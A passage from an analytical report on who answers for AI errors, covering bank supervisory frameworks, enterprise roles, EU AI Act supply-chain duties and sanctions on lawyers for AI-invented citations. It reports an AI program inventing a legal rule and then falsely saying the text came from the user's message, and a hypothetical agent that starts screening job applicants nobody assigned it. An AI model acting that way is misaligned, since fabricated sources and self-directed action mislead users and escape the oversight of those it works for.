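The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, though it indicates what examiners may ask. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting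 AI* (2026).

The OCC used AI to help prepare its own framework and says in a footnote that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. If the framework contains a mistake, banks will take it up with the OCC, not the model provider.

### Who answers inside the enterprise

An enterprise can include thousands of people, so the problem of many hands returns inside it. The bank documents suggest dividing responsibility by role. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, the board and senior managers may decide how much risk to accept, name accountable executives and give each use of AI an owner. The Federal Reserve adds "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who understand the system, are independent of the people who built it, and have enough standing to get it changed. Internal audit then judges whether these controls work, without repeating them.

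Who should write and change the mandate follows fairly naturally from those roles:

| Role | Main task | Part in the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Board and senior management | Decide how much risk to accept and name accountable executives | Approve the limits, and any change that widens them |
| Business owner, such as the head of the legal department | Answer for one use of the system | Write the mandate and propose changes |
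| Risk and legal staff | Challenge the plan and check it against the law | Review the draft, with the power to delay it |
| IT | Connect the system and manage access | Turn the limits into permissions, without changing them alone |
| Users | Do the work and report problems | Report cases that the mandate does not cover |

The business owner should write the mandate because that person knows what the work is for. IT staff often write it instead, since somebody has to fill in the settings when the software arrives. A setting such as "hold contracts above 250,000 euros" then becomes company policy without a decision by anyone who understands contracts. At the manufacturer, the legal department is both the business owner and the usual source of legal review, so someone outside the team that uses the product should challenge the department's draft.

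Morrison Foerster lists what a bank may record before it puts a system into use and after any material change: what the system is and is not for, who or what may start it, which data it may use, which actions it may take, and when a human must review its work or suspend it. The manufacturer's "accept standard terms" covers one of these at best. A better mandate would let the application clear a contract only if liability is capped at or below the contract's value, send every other contract to a senior lawyer whatever its price, and let only the general counsel make changes. The supplier of the control layer could also have turned that mandate into a rule, which nobody could do with the word "standard".

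*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed chief information security officers, the executives who run a company's digital security. Between 15% and 19% of them said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance, and the share was similar in small and large companies.

Where somebody was accountable, that person's job title varied with the size of the company. Among 249 security chiefs at companies with revenue below $1 billion, 26% said they held the role themselves. At companies with $1 billion to $10 billion (192 respondents), the most common answer was the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, at 38%. At larger companies (73 respondents), the most common answer was a head of AI, at only 22%. The survey covered only security chiefs, and other executives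 at the same companies might have named somebody else.

Surveys show the same confusion about who is to blame when AI fails. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52% of technology leaders surveyed by the communications company 8x8 hold the CIO accountable for agents' errors, even when someone else controls the agent. Managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible as AI systems gain autonomy (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) compares several studies and finds that the blame might fall on the chief technology officer, the vendor, the board or someone else.

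These surveys record opinions, not fault, but they reveal a risk in the enterprise view. A company can accept responsibility to outsiders and then pass it to an executive who could not have prevented the failure. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports that experts advise matching security chiefs' authority to their accountability. At the manufacturer, the head of the legal department would need the power to refuse an update, or stop using the product, before being held accountable for its results.

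### The enterprise cannot inspect the model

Critics of the enterprise view apply the same principle to the company as a whole. They argue that the manufacturer should not answer for the providers' mistakes, because it cannot look inside the model, retrain it or stop the application provider from changing the product. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) describes an IBM study of 2,000 senior technology executives, in which two-thirds of the CIOs and chief technology officers said others held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. IBM sells tools for governing AI and gains from that worry, but the bank regulators also acknowledge that vendors keep much of their technology secret.

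Defenders reply first that companies routinely answer for things they cannot inspect. A restaurant can't examine every farm, but it can choose its suppliers and check what they deliver. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly advises AI customers to set minimum standards before choosing a supplier, read the supplier's independent audit for gaps that matter to their own use, and check whether the supplier has fixed the problems the audit found. It also advises them to examine the companies the supplier depends on, which for the manufacturer would include the model provider.

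Selecting among suppliers only works if they differ and publish enough for a buyer to see the difference. It also happens mostly before the purchase, but the manufacturer's trouble began with an update afterwards.

Testing is a better way to deal with updates, because it does not require access to the model. The manufacturer could keep 50 old contracts in which its lawyers have already found uncapped liability clauses, and run them through the application every week. After the update removed the check for liability caps, the warnings would have disappeared from most or all of the 50, and somebody would have noticed before the lawyer approved the 90,000-euro contract.

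Such a test is much less useful for rare errors. If the application misses 5% of uncapped clauses, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one miss in 50 test contracts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it misses 1%, the chance falls to about 39%, and the manufacturer would need around 300 test contracts to raise it to 95%. A large bank can test that many, but a small company with one lawyer probably can't, and it may not have 300 suitable contracts.

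Testing can reveal a fault in the product, but the enterprise has to bargain for repairs and for advance notice of changes. It can also ask for test results, a higher cap on damages or the right to leave if quality drops. OpenAI's indemnity for enterprise customers shows that providers will accept some risk.

Enterprises vary widely in bargaining power. A bank that spends millions can have its own lawyers rewrite the contract, while a small firm gets the standard terms. It can still decline to buy, but that is less practical when its competitors all use similar products or when AI arrives as an update to software it already depends on.

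The replies work well for large enterprises and frequent errors. The claim that the enterprise had control is unconvincing, however, when the enterprise is small or the error is so rare that no reasonable test would find it. A defender can still argue that whoever takes the benefit should take the loss. That argument has merit, but it justifies making the enterprise pay without showing that the enterprise did anything wrong.

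### The manufacturer's contract on this view

The manufacturer has already paid the 400,000 euros, and on this view it should bear that loss unless a contract shifts it. It might reasonably demand compensation from the application provider, which removed the check. But if the manufacturer pays 40,000 euros a year for the product and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, it could recover at most a tenth of the loss, even if the provider admitted fault. An indemnity for output would probably not help either. Such indemnities typically cover claims that the output infringes somebody's rights, and this loss came from a bad contract that the manufacturer signed.

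Inside the company, the head of the legal department answers for the vague mandate and the workload of sixty contracts a day. If IT set the 250,000-euro threshold on its own, the department head should also explain why nobody from the legal team reviewed it. The lawyer who clicked "approve" has the least to answer for, since they set neither the mandate nor the workload.

The enterprise view gives the manufacturer good reasons to fix all of this, and most of the fixes are cheap. It is less persuasive about the missing check, because the application provider knew about its own update and could have warned every customer with one message. If the provider has 500 customers, the enterprise view would require 500 legal departments to build and run their own tests to discover what the provider already knew. Customers with enough bargaining power can get a duty to warn into their contracts, but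 the others would need the law to impose one.

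## Legal duties that follow control along the supply chain

Supporters of the third view want the law to impose duties such as this one, each on whoever can prevent the harm most effectively. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider".

With AI, that party is often upstream of the enterprise, closer to the model. The model provider can correct a weakness once for every product that relies on the model, and the application provider can test an update before any customer receives it. But some precautions are easiest to take downstream. For example, only the manufacturer could have given its lawyer fewer than sixty contracts a day. This view therefore tries to assign each duty to the party with the relevant control, which is not always a supplier.

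Contracts can match some duties to control, but people outside a contract have no say in its terms. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool has no contract with the companies that made it. The applicant needs legal duties that apply regardless of what those companies agreed.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the fullest attempt to create such duties. It distinguishes the model provider from the "provider" of an AI system, normally the application provider, and from the "deployer", normally the enterprise. Its most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because their intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives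 software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

### What a model provider owes the companies that build on it

Article 53 requires a model provider to document its model for regulators and for companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Regulators can ask for an account of how the provider trained and tested the model, including its evaluation results. The companies get separate documents, which must give them a "good understanding" of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

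Annex XII sets out the minimum contents of the documents for those companies, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the provider's acceptable use policy, the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs, the tools needed to connect the model, and information about the training data. The list does not include error rates, so the company that built the contract-review product might learn the maximum length of contract the model can read but not how often it misreads contracts.

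A model provider that did not disclose a known weakness would still struggle to show that it gave its customers a good understanding of the model. Article 53 is harder to apply to a weakness the provider never looked for, and a general-purpose developer may never have tested its model on liability clauses. Providers also owe this duty only to companies that build AI systems, so an enterprise that buys a finished product has no claim to the documents.

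Model providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to produce either set of technical documents. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Providers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

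### What a high-risk system must contain

The provider of a high-risk system has the heaviest duties because it makes the design decisions. For example, Article 12 requires a product that ranks job applicants to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor its performance. If the rankings changed after an update, the logs should help an investigator see the change.

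Article 13 requires the provider to give the enterprise instructions that state the product's purpose, its level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the product works for particular groups of people. They should explain how to interpret the output and how to collect and read the logs. An employer that buys a ranking tool is therefore entitled to accuracy figures, which the application provider might not get from the model provider under Annex XII.

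Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the product so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design should also help that person to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider builds some of these measures into the product and identifies others for the enterprise to carry out. Article 14 can ensure that a stop button exists, but experiments are needed to find out whether a reviewer would notice an error in time to press it.

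Before selling the product, the provider has to check it against these and other requirements in a conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves. They also decide whether their product is high-risk, although the authorities can overrule them. Horion, a lawyer quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, thinks self-assessment "significantly raises the stakes for providers" because their decision can affect the duties of other companies along the chain.

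### What the enterprise must do

Article 26 gives the employer in this example duties that match its control over the product's use. It must follow the instructions and, so far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

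The employer must also monitor the product. If the employer has reason to think that using the product as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend that use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them.

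Article 26 imposes no duty on the individual reviewer. An employer that gives a recruiter 30 seconds for each applicant would have trouble arguing that it had provided the necessary support, and it could not defend itself to the regulator by blaming the recruiter.

Information should also travel back down the chain. The provider must keep collecting evidence about how its product performs after the sale. If it finds that the product doesn't comply with the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the product and inform the enterprises concerned. This duty to inform is the closest the Act comes to requiring the warning that the manufacturer needed.

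### How a company becomes the provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties without intending to. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists three ways in which a distributor, an enterprise or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. The companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
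2. It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Companies update AI products so often that the meaning of "substantial modification" matters a great deal. Schnurr (2026) examines the rule in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, and would benefit from a narrow reading of the term, but Schnurr sets out the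 difficulties on both sides.

The new provider must arrange a conformity assessment for a system it may not have designed. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate. Lawmakers made this duty more specific in 2026. The original provider must, where relevant, hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted technical access, including for testing. Reed and colleagues observed that enterprises may never hear how a model fails, and the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to share that information.

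However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. There is a reasonable case for this exception, because a company that sells a writing assistant shouldn't have to help a customer turn it into an exam-marking system against its wishes. But a customer who does so anyway still takes on the provider's duties and must meet them without the documents. The exception also gives suppliers a strong incentive to exclude high-risk use in their standard terms, whether or not they expect customers to comply.

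The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this tactic less attractive. Under the draft, a provider could not keep a system out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, it could not advertise an assistant to recruiters and exclude recruitment in the terms. The Commission would also treat a system as high-risk from the start if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

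Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the models under an open-source licence.

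A firm that sells a control layer would need such an agreement if an application provider built the layer into a high-risk product. The duty probably would not apply if an enterprise bought the layer separately, because the agreement is between the system's provider and its suppliers. This is strange, since the software does the same job in both cases.

Schnurr points out that a supplier can avoid the duty to help a new provider by excluding high-risk use, but that the paragraph on written agreements contains no such exception. A model provider that forbids recruitment uses might therefore still have to negotiate an agreement with a company that put its model into a recruitment tool. The 2026 amendment changed both paragraphs but did not resolve the conflict.

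That amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added fines for companies that fail to cooperate or make the written agreement. The maximum fine is the higher of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company, and the lower of the two for a smaller one.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on its own data, usually does not become a model provider with duties under Article 53. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, it becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines give an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

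If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text). Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of contracts would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly 1/55,000 of the threshold.

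Developers often keep their training figures secret. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. It may be exempt even from that duty if it uses the modified model purely internally, but Schnurr notes that the model must also not pose a systemic risk, its use must not affect people's rights, and the internal process must not be essential to a product or service for others. A model first used only internally can easily end up supporting a service to customers.

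Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system much more easily than it can become a model provider. Fine-tuning a model on 100 million tokens is well short of what would make it a model provider, but it can become a system provider by writing a page of instructions that tells an unmodified model to rank job applicants.

### Who is the provider when AI helps with recruitment?

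Schnurr tests these rules on several invented recruitment cases. In one, a retailer buys a high-risk product that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the product to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer becomes the provider. (If the video feature inferred applicants' emotions, the retailer would have a worse problem, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace with few exceptions.)

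Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the product for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate. Each change could affect who gets an interview, even if nobody touches the code. How a change is classified depends largely on what the vendor planned for in its first conformity assessment. A vendor that assesses a wide range of uses and updates at the start does more work then, but it and its customers have less to reassess later.

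Another company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though the underlying technology stayed the same.

This seems right because the company decided to rank people and wrote the prompt, while the supplier of the chat system may not know about the tool. But the company can't see inside the model, so it depends on the supplier for information about the model's weaknesses. Article 25's cooperation rule does not entitle the company to that information if the supplier validly excluded high-risk use.

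**A general assistant in the HR department.** A third company gives all its employees the same sort of chat system as an everyday assistant. Its HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare applicants' skills, experience and degrees. It is unclear whether this use changes the system's purpose enough to make the employer a provider.

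If casual use is enough to make an employer the provider of a high-risk system, many employers will become providers because of what a few recruiters typed. Schnurr warns that this would conflict with the Act's aim of regulating in proportion to risk, and gives the similar case of university teachers who use an assistant to write model answers and then mark exams by hand. But if casual use never counts, an employer can avoid the rules by not buying a proper recruitment tool, even though a table that helps a recruiter choose five applicants out of fifty serves much the same purpose as a ranking.

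The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, which might cover one that only summarises a CV. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and comparing how well applicants suit a job looks a lot like profiling.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the assistant may already count as high-risk if the supplier promotes it for every kind of office work and does not consistently exclude recruitment. The supplier would then be the provider and the employer only the deployer. The supplier's marketing could therefore shift the heavier duties from the employer to the supplier, even if the recruiter used the assistant in exactly the same way.

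Before a court settles this, an employer can allow summaries and forbid comparisons in its mandate, and buy an assessed product if recruiters want more than summaries. A written ban won't stop staff from pasting in fifty CVs, so the employer would also have to check how they use the assistant.

**An agent that starts screening on its own.** In the last case, the supplier turns the assistant into an agent by adding planning and access to tools. Once connected to a company's systems, the agent may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. For example, a sales manager might ask it to clear a crowded inbox. It finds 200 job applications, sorts them into promising and unpromising, and drafts the rejections.

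If a purpose-built product did this, it would be high-risk. But the supplier did not intend the agent for recruitment, and neither the employer nor the sales manager decided to use it for that. Schnurr finds that Article 25 is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps determine whether the agent is high-risk, but not which company made it so.

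The principle behind this view leads to a better answer than the text of Article 25. The employer can easily deny the agent access to job applications, and the supplier can easily design the agent to ask before it sorts people. Each should have to take its own precaution, regardless of who counts as the provider.

The Commission could settle some of these questions in separate guidelines on Article 25, which it was still preparing in May 2026. There was no sign of a published version by early December.

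### Which duties apply now

Most of the duties in those cases are not yet in force. Under the Act, they were due to apply to recruitment and other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, including Article 53. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
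| 2 August 2026 | The EU's AI Office can enforce the duties of model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12 to 14, 25 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Sources differ on when lawmakers adopted the postponement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May. The regulation itself is dated 8 July 2026 and states that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

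The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers over them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Preparations for the high-risk rules are going more slowly. A provider that follows an official "harmonised standard" can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management for providers, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

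Many products will remain exempt for some time after the rules take effect. The European Parliament and Council exempted systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers later sales of the same type and model, so a vendor could launch a recruitment product in November 2027 and keep selling it to new customers under the old rules. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives vendors a reason to put off improvements that would trigger the new duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

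### Does the Act put the duties in the right place?

*Regulating AI Agents* describes how the Act divides duties along the supply chain. Lawmakers wrote the Act before agents came into wide use, and the paper argues that a framework designed for conventional systems fits agents poorly. It criticizes how the Act allocates monitoring and enforcement, its reliance on industry self-regulation, and the resources that governments have devoted to it.

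The objection to self-regulation is partly right, since the provider of a recruitment tool both classifies its product and assesses it. A defender can reply that European law also lets many toy manufacturers assess their own products, and that the threat of fines deters most of them from cheating. But toy manufacturers can check their products against detailed standards, while providers of AI systems still lack most of theirs, which makes it easier for a provider to pass its own assessment.

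The 2026 amendment partly resolves the enforcement question by giving the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose model and application come from the same company or corporate group. This helps when a model developer sells its own agent. In a chain like the manufacturer's, where the model and the application come from separate companies, the AI Office supervises the model provider and national authorities supervise the other two companies. If a failure involves all three, no single regulator can examine the whole of it.

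*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed and colleagues, describes a different problem, that of hidden risks. Article 25 makes it harder for a supplier to keep a risk confidential, though it still protects trade secrets. It does little about risks that the supplier doesn't know of or that arise only when two suppliers' parts interact, because no one can disclose a risk they haven't discovered.

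Besides disclosure, the Act relies on logs, monitoring and incident reports to reveal problems once a system is in use. This works reasonably well for a fault inside one product, but less well for interactions between products, because each provider monitors its own system. In Schnurr's hospital example, an acceptable update to one vendor's product can disrupt another's.

Reed and colleagues also argue against assigning all the responsibility to one of several contributors, which Article 25 comes close to doing. The company that builds a recruiting tool takes on every duty of a high-risk provider, although its supplier still controls the underlying chat system. A practical reason for this is that a regulator needs one company to sign the conformity assessment. The original supplier's duty to cooperate should make up for what that company doesn't know.

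This reply depends on the supplier's cooperation, so it fails once the supplier has excluded high-risk use. The exclusion is fair when the supplier really tries to prevent such uses, for example by closing the accounts of customers who ignore it. But a supplier that knowingly takes money from recruitment companies while its terms forbid use in recruitment should have to hand over the documents. The guidelines on Article 25 would be a good place to make that distinction.

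### The manufacturer's contract under the Act

Most of these duties would not help the manufacturer, even after 2027, because contract review is not on the high-risk list in Annex III. The only legal work on that list is helping courts, or bodies that settle disputes in a similar way, to research and apply the law, so systems used by a company's own lawyers to review contracts are not covered.

The remaining duties are limited. The model provider must give the application provider the documents that Article 53 describes, which might have mentioned that the model sometimes misreads clauses. The application provider and the manufacturer must both support their staff in learning about AI, but the European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026 and made clear that no employee has to reach a particular level of knowledge. The Act does not require the application provider to tell the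 manufacturer that it removed the check for liability caps.

The legal duties would be very different if the product screened job applicants and an update had removed a check that stopped it from penalising career breaks. The provider would have to determine whether this was a substantial modification and, if so, assess the product again. It would also have to keep its instructions accurate and, if the product no longer complied, correct it and inform customers. The employer would have to give its reviewers the training, authority and support to reject a bad ranking.

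One reason to treat the cases differently is that the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, none of which is harmed when a manufacturer loses 400,000 euros on a bad contract. Lawmakers may also expect companies to protect themselves in a way that job applicants cannot. But the argument for placing duties on whoever can most easily prevent the harm applies to financial losses too, because one email from the application provider would have been as easy to send, and as useful, whatever kind of harm it prevented.

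The manufacturer could use the Act as a guide when it next negotiates its contract. Besides notice of updates, it could require the application provider to state the product's accuracy on liability clauses and disclose known failure modes. Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish free model contract terms for high-risk providers and their suppliers, which an enterprise could adapt for ordinary software.

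## The professional who approves the output answers for it

Professionals answered for other people's work long before AI. If a law firm partner signs a letter that a trainee drafted and the letter is wrong, the client complains about the partner. Supporters of the fourth view think AI doesn't change this, so in their view the lawyer who approved the manufacturer's contract should answer for it as if they had reviewed it without AI.

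The argument for holding the professional responsible is partly that they are fit to judge the output. Lawyers train for years, and a regulator can take away their licence. They owe their client loyalty and care, whereas an application provider may owe its customer little beyond what the contract says. A lawyer can also explain a decision. If the manufacturer's board asks why anyone accepted an uncapped liability clause, the lawyer can describe what they checked and assumed, and a court or regulator can test the answer. A model will produce an explanation too, but it may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

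This view also addresses Matthias's worry that learning machines leave no one to blame. The lawyer could not control how the model read the clause, but did control whether to approve the contract. By approving it, they accepted responsibility for something they had not made, as the partner does with the trainee's letter, whether or not anyone could have predicted what the model would do.

### What lawyers owe when they use AI

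In the United States, the usual starting point is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which applies the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but states base their own binding rules on the model rules.

To be competent, a lawyer must understand what a tool can and can't do, but need not be an expert in it. How much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. One of the opinion's examples is close to the manufacturer's case. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. But lawyers may not leave matters of professional judgment to the tool alone.

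The duty of candour to a court is stricter. Before filing anything, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. The opinion also requires managing lawyers to set a clear policy on AI, and supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and other staff meet their professional obligations when they use it.

English judges have since put more pressure on those managers. *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* was a 2025 case about lawyers who had put unchecked AI output before a court, or were suspected of it. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior High Court judge, held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when somebody else did the research. She compared this to relying on a trainee's work. Sharp also called for "practical and effective measures" from managing partners and other leaders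 of the profession, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether these leaders had met their responsibilities.

### Sanctions for invented law

By 9 June 2026, a database kept by the data scientist Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 legal cases involving material that AI had invented, as Joanna Goodman reported that month in the *Law Gazette*. Of these, 1,115 were in the United States and 59 were in the UK.

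In one of the British cases, an invented rule got past three lawyers. The law firm Pinsent Masons had asked a court to transfer a set of insolvency cases from a practitioner who was changing firms, and to release him from liability for them. The judge asked what power the court had to release a liquidator. A junior solicitor asked an AI program that the firm was piloting, and it made up a rule that expressly granted the power.

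In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) reconstructed what happened next from witness statements, messages and 59 pages of the junior's chats with the program. The program's replies repeatedly included warnings to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The junior sent the letter nine minutes after the last warning, apparently without checking. The partner had already called the draft "good to go", so the senior associate gave it only a quick look. She had once searched the Insolvency Act for the same power and found nothing, but assumed the junior had found something she had missed. Neither supervisor knew that the junior had used AI.

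When Mullen pointed out that the rule did not exist, the firm sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, which falsely described the invented text as a summary of several real provisions. Mullen thought a frank explanation and apology at that point might have ended the matter, apart from the clients' costs.

Instead, Mullen publicly admonished the partner, the senior associate and the firm. The firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and was paying its former clients' extra costs. The judgment doesn't name the junior, but the regulator knows who they are and can investigate all three lawyers.

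The AI supplier faced no penalty because the court was enforcing duties that lawyers, not software companies, owe to it. The program had also given better advice about checking than anyone at the firm did. But it had invented the rule, and when the junior asked for the quotation's source, it replied that the text came from the junior's own message.

Two American cases also ended in penalties for lawyers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

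Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a harsher outcome in New York. A federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Ending a case usually hurts the client too, so holding a professional accountable does not always protect the person who relied on them.

Invented citations are the easiest cases for this view because anyone who looks up the rule can see that it isn't there. Mullen accepted that the lawyers were probably under pressure but did not think this excused a failure to check. David Howorth of Avvoka, a contract-software company, argues that a plausible clause that is wrong for the deal is harder to spot. Alex Smith of iManage, which sells document software to law firms, told Goodman that opponents tend to catch errors in court, while errors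 in a contract can go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### Doctors and the final call

Doctors who use AI are in a similar position. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, six of them doctors, about the AI systems they used in their jobs. The doctors' software suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems in scans. "We make the final call," said one radiologist. The doctors decided what to do, and overruling the software was an ordinary part of their work.

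That radiologist also wanted the software to warn when it might perform badly on a particular scan, for example because of the angle or the thickness of the image slices. Few contract-review products could give much indication of how reliable they are on a particular clause, but a lawyer has the same basic protection as the radiologist, because both can examine the original and disagree with the software.

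### What legal AI suppliers say

Companies that sell legal AI mostly endorse this view. Harvey's *Why Attorney Oversight Makes Legal AI More Powerful* argues that oversight keeps lawyers "accountable for professional judgment" while they benefit from automation. Harvey's competitor Legora expects agents to carry out whole legal workflows while human lawyers oversee them. Smith at iManage also holds that the lawyer handling the case is responsible for the output, whether a model or a human researcher produced it.

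The suppliers have an obvious interest in saying so. If the lawyer answers for every output, a supplier can sell to thousands of lawyers without taking on a lawyer's liability for the advice. Harvey's article is also a sales pitch and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Harvey warns that products with less oversight may shift risk onto the customer, but the customer carries the professional risk with Harvey's product too, since the customer's lawyers answer for whatever they approve. In return, Harvey offers citations and logs that should make checking easier.

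None of this makes the suppliers wrong. Bar associations and courts, which have no software to sell, reached much the same conclusion.

Hron (2026), chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and AI products, identifies one of the arrangement's main weaknesses in *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable*: "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human." Lawyers used to find the sources, read them and decide which ones mattered. An AI agent now does much of this, and it may lose context between steps or paraphrase a statute whose meaning depends on its exact wording. The lawyer has to answer for all these steps after seeing only the finished memo.

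Hron proposes making every step open to inspection, with lasting logs and sources a lawyer can trace, though the article concedes that most systems don't meet this standard. It doesn't say who should answer for the result when a supplier's system falls short. The natural conclusion is that the supplier should share the blame, because it sold the product on the understanding that a lawyer would check it and then made checking impractical.

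### The moral crumple zone

Critics of this view worry that the reviewer will take the blame for everyone else's mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

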